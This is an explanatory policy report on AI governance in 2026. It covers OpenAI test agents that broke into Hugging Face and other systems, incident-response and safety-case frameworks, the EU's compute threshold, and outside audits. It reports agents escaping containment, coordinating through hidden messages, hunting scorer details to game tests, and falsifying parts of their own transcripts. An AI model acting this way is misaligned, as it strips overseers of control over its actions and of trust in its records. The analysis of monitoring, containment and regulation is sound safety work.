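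Even a check before the July tests would have come weeks after the first warning signs. Agents first left messages for one another during training on 12 May, and one got unintended internet access on 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the leaders handling it did not know how much the agents had been communicating. They fixed the faults they had found and let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

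OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company admitted its part in the breach, reports that staff using a model built for long tasks internally also saw failures that the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on those failures.

### Training pauses and reviews at each stage

After the breach, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that involved running code or using tools with internet access, then decided which kinds of work could resume. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training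 for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. The company cited both the breach and Astra's cyber capabilities as reasons.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, which gives developers under commercial pressure a reason to monitor less.

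In September, despite the first round of repairs, another internal model briefly gained limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that training resumed on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

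On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out separate safety reviews for three stages. During research, when OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. A model must pass a review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before it is released to the public. At these later stages, OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls built into the product.

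The reviews come early enough to catch problems that a release check would miss, but OpenAI conducts them itself. It writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, so the group's involvement seems optional. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee them.

### A safety case for a training run

OpenAI has also begun to apply safety cases to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal, because new capabilities make models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. Buhl and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

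A safety case for a training run has to cover the computers around the model as well as the model itself. Suppose Alder wants to continue training Alder-4, the successor to Alder-3, on ten million tasks that involve running code.

Alder claims there is at most a 1 per cent chance that an agent will reach an outside system during the run without Alder stopping it in time.

This claim is based on multiplying three numbers. Agents try to escape in one task out of 10,000, which makes 1,000 attempts. The isolation fails in at most one attempt out of 1,000, so Alder expects at most one escape. The monitors catch 99 per cent of escapes in time, so the expected number of uncaught escapes is at most 0.01, and the chance that any escape goes uncaught is at most 1 per cent.

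Each number needs evidence. Logs from earlier training give the rate of escape attempts, and staged escapes show how often the monitors detect them. To test the isolation, a red team of AI agents makes 3,000 attempts to escape, and none succeeds. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded on average, the chance of all 3,000 failing would be only 5 per cent. This evidence is valid only if the red team is at least as skilled as Alder-4.

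A reviewer who had read about Hugging Face would object that the argument treats each escape as independent. Alder-4's agents might share what they discover, as OpenAI's did. The chance of at least one escape is up to 63 per cent. If the first escape leads to 50, and the monitors independently miss each with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance that they miss at least one is 39 per cent. The overall risk of an uncaught escape is then up to about 25 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Alder could reduce this risk by stopping all similar agents as soon as the monitors catch one, but would have to show that the shutdown works faster than the agents can share their discovery.

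The case also needs withdrawal conditions, which are events that invalidate it and stop the run. Alder might choose any escape, any hidden message between agents, more than 1,000 tries, a monitor outage, or a new checkpoint that is better at hacking than the red team's agents. Alder should also name who can approve a restart, preferably someone who isn't responsible for finishing the run on time. If OpenAI had applied such conditions, it would have stopped the training about six weeks before the breach because of what its team noticed in late May.

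The risk estimate is only as reliable as Alder's assumptions, and Alder has an interest in choosing favourable ones. Outsiders can help with this. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors whose work complements its safety cases.

### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and evaluation. They use the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" because, according to ExecutiveGov, an executive order directed agencies to do so.

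National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task or the measures that ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The Hugging Face breach was both a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, and an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target.

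The ten practices follow an incident from preparation to reporting.

| Phase | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls; 2. Get staff and procedures ready | Start a run only if senior leaders accept the risk |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Test and protect the monitors | Keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence; 6. Shut down unwanted activity | Pause agents similar to the one that misbehaved |
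| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify the government; 10. Inform the public | Warn third parties even if they were not the final target |

Several practices address what went wrong at OpenAI. Practice 7 would have required the company to verify after the July outage that its containment worked before resuming the tests. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies also advise using AI systems to test controls only where actions outside the task could not harm critical systems. OpenAI continuously has its strongest models attack its own containment, so it needs to take as much care with these exercises as with the original tests.

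The word "uninstructed" excludes some harmful cases. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies count the agent's actions as instructed, even though the harm to the victim may be the same. Anthropic's incidents are hard to classify because its models treated the systems they attacked as part of the exercise. The guidance mentions agents that exploit a weakness caused by human error, so it may cover these incidents.

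The agencies ask developers to first meet any legal reporting duties, including reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and then to voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI (the testing centre within NIST) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should explain which systems an agent compromised and why it acted as it did. NIST also plans to update its general incident guidance for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

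Although the practices are voluntary, a National Law Review article predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, for example in a lawsuit. But it also advises companies to consider having their lawyers direct investigations to preserve legal confidentiality, which could leave outsiders with less information about what happened.

### What outsiders learned, and when

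Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

| Date in 2026 | What came out | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI models under test were responsible | OpenAI |
| 28 July | The models had also used four accounts on four other services | OpenAI |
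| 5 August | The agents had coordinated through a message board | OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI had missed warning signs since May, and about 700 agents had taken part | OpenAI; Wijk and colleagues |
| September | OpenAI's agents had accessed Australia's Medicare portal in June | OpenAI, to the Australian government |
| October | OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity | OpenAI |

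The early accounts were incomplete. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were looking more for information about how the scorer worked, so hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the break-in. OpenAI also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Its August timeline dates its alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

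Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the breach independently, spent six days at OpenAI, received over a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they could describe the terms of the investigation. They stated that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the team examined, so investigators need logs that agents cannot alter.

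However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. This excluded the missed warnings in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network and the planned repairs. Outsiders therefore have good evidence of what the agents did that week, but depend on OpenAI to explain why the training produced such agents and whether the repairs will work. METR has since called for investigations that cover both questions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

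In the Medicare case, TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days after the breach, a much longer wait than Hugging Face had. Organizations often keep the relevant logs for 90 days, so a victim with that policy would have had six days left to save the evidence. After a four-month delay like Google's, those logs would already have been deleted.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

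NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing, an ongoing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, from incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated authority. Voluntary sharing suits near-misses and unexplained behaviour, which are hard to define in law and which companies may hide if reporting them leads to punishment. In this case, it produced far more detail than a short legal notice would have. But under voluntary sharing the company chooses when to disclose, and a victim that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't ask about it.

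A sensible rule would require developers to notify victims and a government body promptly, but leave most of the technical explanation for later. The first notice needs only the date, the systems affected and the evidence to preserve, which a developer can provide before it knows why its agents misbehaved.

Existing reporting duties only partly cover incidents before release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, whether or not they have released the model. Most categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody has reported injuries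 from the Hugging Face breach, so a duty to report it would probably depend on the deception category.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal compliance document, covers some internally deployed models whose risk comes from circumventing oversight. That is closer to what happened in July, but the framework concerns only catastrophic or systemic risks. It might not cover an agent that enters a government portal and does little damage, although the portal's owner would still need to know about the intrusion.

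A bill in the US Senate would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, The Vanguard USA reports. A deadline counted from the intrusion would have brought the Medicare notice 81 days sooner, but one counted from discovery might have changed little if OpenAI found the access only when it reviewed its agents' past activity. A reporting deadline therefore needs a duty to monitor tests and keep logs, because developers that monitor less carefully will find fewer incidents to report.

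## Training compute as a legal trigger: the EU's 10^25 FLOP rule

The EU's AI Act requires developers of some general-purpose models to test them and report incidents. It determines which models are covered mainly by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. If a model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the Act presumes that it poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm on a large scale across the EU. The developer must then meet the Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models, whatever its customers use the model for.

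### Which models the rule covers

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the legal test as it stood on 27 July 2026. A model poses a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to have such capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria for designation, which include the number of parameters (weights) and the size and quality of the training data.

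The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The model must also be able to generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the Act. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, 10^23 FLOP is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset.

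The Act calls the company that develops a model and puts it on the market the provider. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider whose model poses a systemic risk must also:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute condition, or of learning that the model will meet it
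- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- report serious incidents, and possible remedies, without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

Publishing the weights under an open licence frees a provider from some documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

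A provider can contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The provider bears the burden of proof. Test results far below those of the leading models would help its case. Good safety classifiers would not rebut the presumption, because they limit the use of a capability without removing it.

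### Estimating a model's training compute

For the usual kind of language model, a developer can estimate training compute from two numbers:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token of training text, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

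6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This figure is nearly four times the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same number, according to the German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would need about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below the threshold.

The other method calculates compute from the hardware. Suppose Alder trains Alder-4 on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40 per cent of that speed in practice. The chips together perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so the run passes 10^25 operations on its 29th day.

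In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compare the two methods and warn that complex model designs make compute harder to estimate. For example, DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the parameters in use and 6 × 10^25 for all of them. The first figure is right because the idle parameters need almost no computation. A regulator who used the total parameter count would wrongly put the model far above the threshold.

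### Companies that modify someone else's model

A company that modifies another developer's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the company doesn't know the original figure, it can use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*). A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its modification (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models and that a small change should not burden them unduly (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*).

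This limit is high. A company would have to train Llama 3.1 405B on another 5.2 trillion tokens to reach it. A hospital supplier that adapts the model with a billion tokens of medical text uses about one five-thousandth of that.

But how much compute a modification takes is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Someone could remove an open model's refusals with far less compute than the limit. The rule usually will not apply to that person, so the original provider has to consider this risk before publishing the weights.

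### Why the EU chose compute

A year earlier, Lennart Heim, who also worked on the Commission's study, and Leonie Koessler had argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is simple and cheap to calculate and that more of it tends to produce more capable models. The rule is also hard to get around, since a developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model if it uses the same design and training method.

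A developer also knows its training compute early. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the Act's introductory text assumes providers can tell in advance when they will pass the threshold, because training takes so much planning. Alder would know when it booked 10,000 chips for two months, before it had a model to test, so it might have to notify the Commission before training ends.

Measuring compute also avoids some of the problems with capability tests. The figure doesn't depend on how much effort testers put into elicitation, and a model cannot lower it by deliberately underperforming. A large training run is hard to hide completely because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but a developer could much more easily misstate how many operations those chips performed. Wouter Seinen, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, objects that it is unclear how the Commission will audit the computation.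 An outsider would need reliable records from the chips or the data centre to confirm a declared figure.

### How the threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take a third of that in one year and a ninth, about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, in two years. The presumption would no longer cover a new model with that capability. After a little over four years, the capability would take only 10^23 FLOP, the level at which a model first counts as general-purpose.

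Meanwhile, frontier developers are using more and more compute, so models trained with just over 10^25 FLOP fall further behind the best ones but remain subject to the same duties. The Commission could correct this by raising the threshold, but it would need to lower the threshold to keep up with gains in efficiency.

How the threshold should change depends on the rule's purpose. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise it as models advance. But a model that could help a novice produce a dangerous virus is still dangerous after a better model appears, although it then adds less marginal risk. A rule against that danger needs to apply at a fixed level of capability. The compute needed to reach that level falls every year, so the threshold would have to fall too,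 and a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. It also allows the Commission to add benchmarks. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in July 2026 and appears not to have changed by early December.

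### Computation that the usual estimate misses

The Act counts all computation intended to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Reinforcement learning therefore counts, but a developer who enters only the initial training text into the formula will leave it out. Suppose Alder-4 uses 100 billion parameters for each token and first trains on ten trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. During reinforcement learning, it generates ten trillion tokens of attempted solutions and trains on half of them. Generation takes two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP in total, and training takes six, or 3 × 10^24. The total is then 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

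Compute used to run the model doesn't count toward the threshold, although it can raise capability considerably, as it did on the UK AI Security Institute's network range. For a model the size of Alder-4, a full attempt of 100 million tokens takes roughly 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. A user could run the model with a hundred times as much compute and get a more capable attacker without changing the model's legal status.

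Distillation is a more direct way around the rule. Suppose a competitor collects answers from Alder-4 and uses them to train a model with 30 billion parameters on five trillion tokens. This takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold, even though the new model benefits from the compute Alder used to train Alder-4. The Commission's guidelines treat a smaller variant of a general-purpose model as general-purpose too, but that does not settle whether the competitor must count Alder's compute, which it may not know, towards the 10^25 threshold.

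### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of the rule accept most of these objections. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy", according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Heim and Koessler see it as an initial filter for models worth examining, not as a measure of how dangerous they are or what safeguards they need. On this view, catching a harmless model does little harm because its provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can still designate a dangerous model that the filter misses.

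This is a good defence of the rule for the largest developers, whose models probably exceed the threshold by so much that a 30 per cent error in the estimate would not change whether they are covered. It is less convincing for efficient or distilled models, because the two ways of correcting a mistake are not equally reliable. A provider has good reason to object if the rule covers its model unnecessarily, but little reason to draw attention to a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

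The Commission therefore has to find such models itself. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people at the AI Office work on AI safety. They could test any published open-weight model that scores unusually well for its size, but would struggle to discover one that a company uses only internally. The Commission has said it is looking for alternative measures that are almost as easy to use. One way to make the filter less dependent on efficiency would be to run a short set of standard capability tests on models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, though this would mean testing many more models.

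### Adding conditions about the company

American legislators have combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold. SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024 that the governor vetoed, originally covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Critics objected that it would eventually cover far more than frontier models as computing became cheaper, so legislators added a condition that training cost at least $100 million. At an assumed $2 an hour for each of Alder's chips, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $139 million. At half that price, it would cost about $69 million, and a developer could exceed 10^26 FLOP without being covered by the bill.

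California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, keeps 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for a frontier model but applies its full requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally used conditions based on training cost. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the law close to California's and added the same revenue condition.

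In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating any company whose yearly spending on AI research or computing exceeds a set amount, instead of basing the trigger on individual models. They argue mainly that the danger no longer comes from a single model, since capability also depends on the software around it and the computing power available when it runs. Under this approach, regulators could also examine matters that no model test covers, such as how a company protects its research secrets or guards against sabotage by employees.

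| Rule or proposal | Condition for the model | Condition for the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 FLOP and at least $100 million in training costs | None |
| SB 53, fullest duties | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
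| Ball and Ramakrishnan | None | Yearly spending on AI research or computing above a set amount |

Whether a law covers a model can depend heavily on the compute threshold chosen. Llama 3.1 405B is well above the EU's threshold but used less than half the compute needed to count as a frontier model under California's law.

Revenue is a convenient measure because companies already keep accounts, but a laboratory that has raised several billion dollars and sells nothing would escape the revenue condition, however powerful its models. Spending is a better indication of what a company can build, and a spending trigger would also have covered the unreleased prototype behind the Hugging Face breach. However, it would miss a small company that cheaply distils or modifies a dangerous model. A combined rule could regulate large spenders at the company level and let a regulator designate individual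 models from anyone else.

The AI Act requires more of the developers it covers than most laws do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found none outside the EU with a binding duty for model developers to evaluate their models.

### What the Code of Practice asks

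The Act states its duties in general terms, so the Commission had independent experts draft a voluntary Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, but a provider may use other means. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

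The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories write a framework that explains how they identify and analyse risks and decide whether they are acceptable, and they send the AI Office a report on each model. In many cases they also use outside evaluators. For a serious cybersecurity breach, they should send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved. The Code also suggests safeguards such as giving vetted users access first, as OpenAI did with Astra.

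Signatories must also assign responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This could help with the kind of problem OpenAI had in July, when leaders let the tests resume without knowing what another team had noticed. But signatories still set their own levels of acceptable risk, so the Code only partly answers the objection that developers grade themselves.

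### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how providers must give evaluators technical access and how the Commission chooses independent experts.

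The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer can also lead to a fine.

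The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

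The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's similar incidents then became the main test of the new powers. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, and how they had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026) that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

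The Commission received the answers on 24 November and had not announced a fine by early December. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Officially, the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the answers.

An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) calls for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market. Its signatories also want the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' declarations about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on these declarations.

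The dispute over OpenAI and Anthropic, however, is about when the duties begin rather than how much compute the models used. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Act does not apply during tests, but does if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

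That reading would close a dangerous gap, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording, because placing a model on the market normally means supplying it to others, which an agent does not do by breaking into a server. The Commission has a stronger argument based on the duty to assess risks from a model's development, which would have little effect if it began only at release. If a model later reaches the market, the Commission could fault the provider for not assessing those risks earlier. It would be harder to apply the duty to a prototype that never leaves the laboratory, even if its training took far more than 10^25 FLOP.

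## Outside audits: Illinois's audit law and the embedded evaluators

The European Commission can demand documents from developers, but it still depends heavily on what they declare. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor to check them every year. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required transparency and incident reports from large developers, but Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit as well, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

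### What the Illinois law requires

The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to the same large developers as California's SB 53, those that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In the framework, each company must explain how it sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages its internal use of models.

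The auditor checks whether the company has complied with these duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. This makes it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but the law still lets it write a weak one. Suppose Alder's framework sets a threshold of ten practice networks out of twenty and promises two weeks of elicitation before each release. If Alder spent only three days on elicitation, the auditor should report it. But if Alder had set the threshold at nineteen networks and kept to it, the auditor could find Alder fully compliant.

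Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may forbid copying and note-taking, and may require the auditor to read everything at the developer's premises.

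The Act does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or run its own tests, and a developer could dispute whether "materials" includes model weights. The Act protects employees who report safety concerns to state or federal officials, but it does not list the auditor as a recipient of protected reports.

The audit report must describe any material departures from the requirements, assess the company's internal controls and explain the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may redact trade secrets and information whose release could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns allow, it must say what kind of information it removed and why. The state is guaranteed only the redacted version, so the attorney general may have to enforce the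 law without seeing the most sensitive findings.

A developer that fails to have an audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine is at most 0.2 per cent of revenue, compared with up to 3 per cent under the EU's AI Act. A large developer could easily afford the fine, but a public lawsuit by the attorney general would probably do more damage.

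California has also considered regulating auditors. AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public registry in which AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, and a way to report an auditor's misconduct. A registry could help a developer or regulator avoid an auditor with a bad record, but enrolment alone would not show that an auditor is competent to test a frontier model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

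In September 2026, well before the first Illinois audits, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman pledged "employee-like access" to internal systems.

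On 29 September, both companies also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI describes its commitment as independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Both descriptions could cover anything from a short review to a permanent team of investigators. The government has not explained how it will monitor compliance.

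Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers got company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

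OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside assessors, whose access is narrower.

| Host | Evaluator | What it examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in predefined categories |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Narrower questions | Anthropic must approve |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine control | Two reports, after redaction |
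| OpenAI | METR | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitors | After redaction |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | After redaction |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and only employees whom OpenAI has authorized. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, this rule would stop Apollo from publishing a misunderstanding as fact, but it would also let OpenAI block a true account that no document records. Apollo could then tell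 readers that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach until the company fired him, accuses OpenAI of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. The critics are right that the assessors don't have employee-like access, but as thezvi observes, their access plausibly meets OpenAI's weaker commitment under the accord.

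By early December, there was little to judge the embedded programmes by. METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, but it was already reviewing such reports before it got the new access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project at OpenAI, announced on 13 November, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project there. Apollo therefore can't finish before mid-March 2027.

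### What each kind of access can establish

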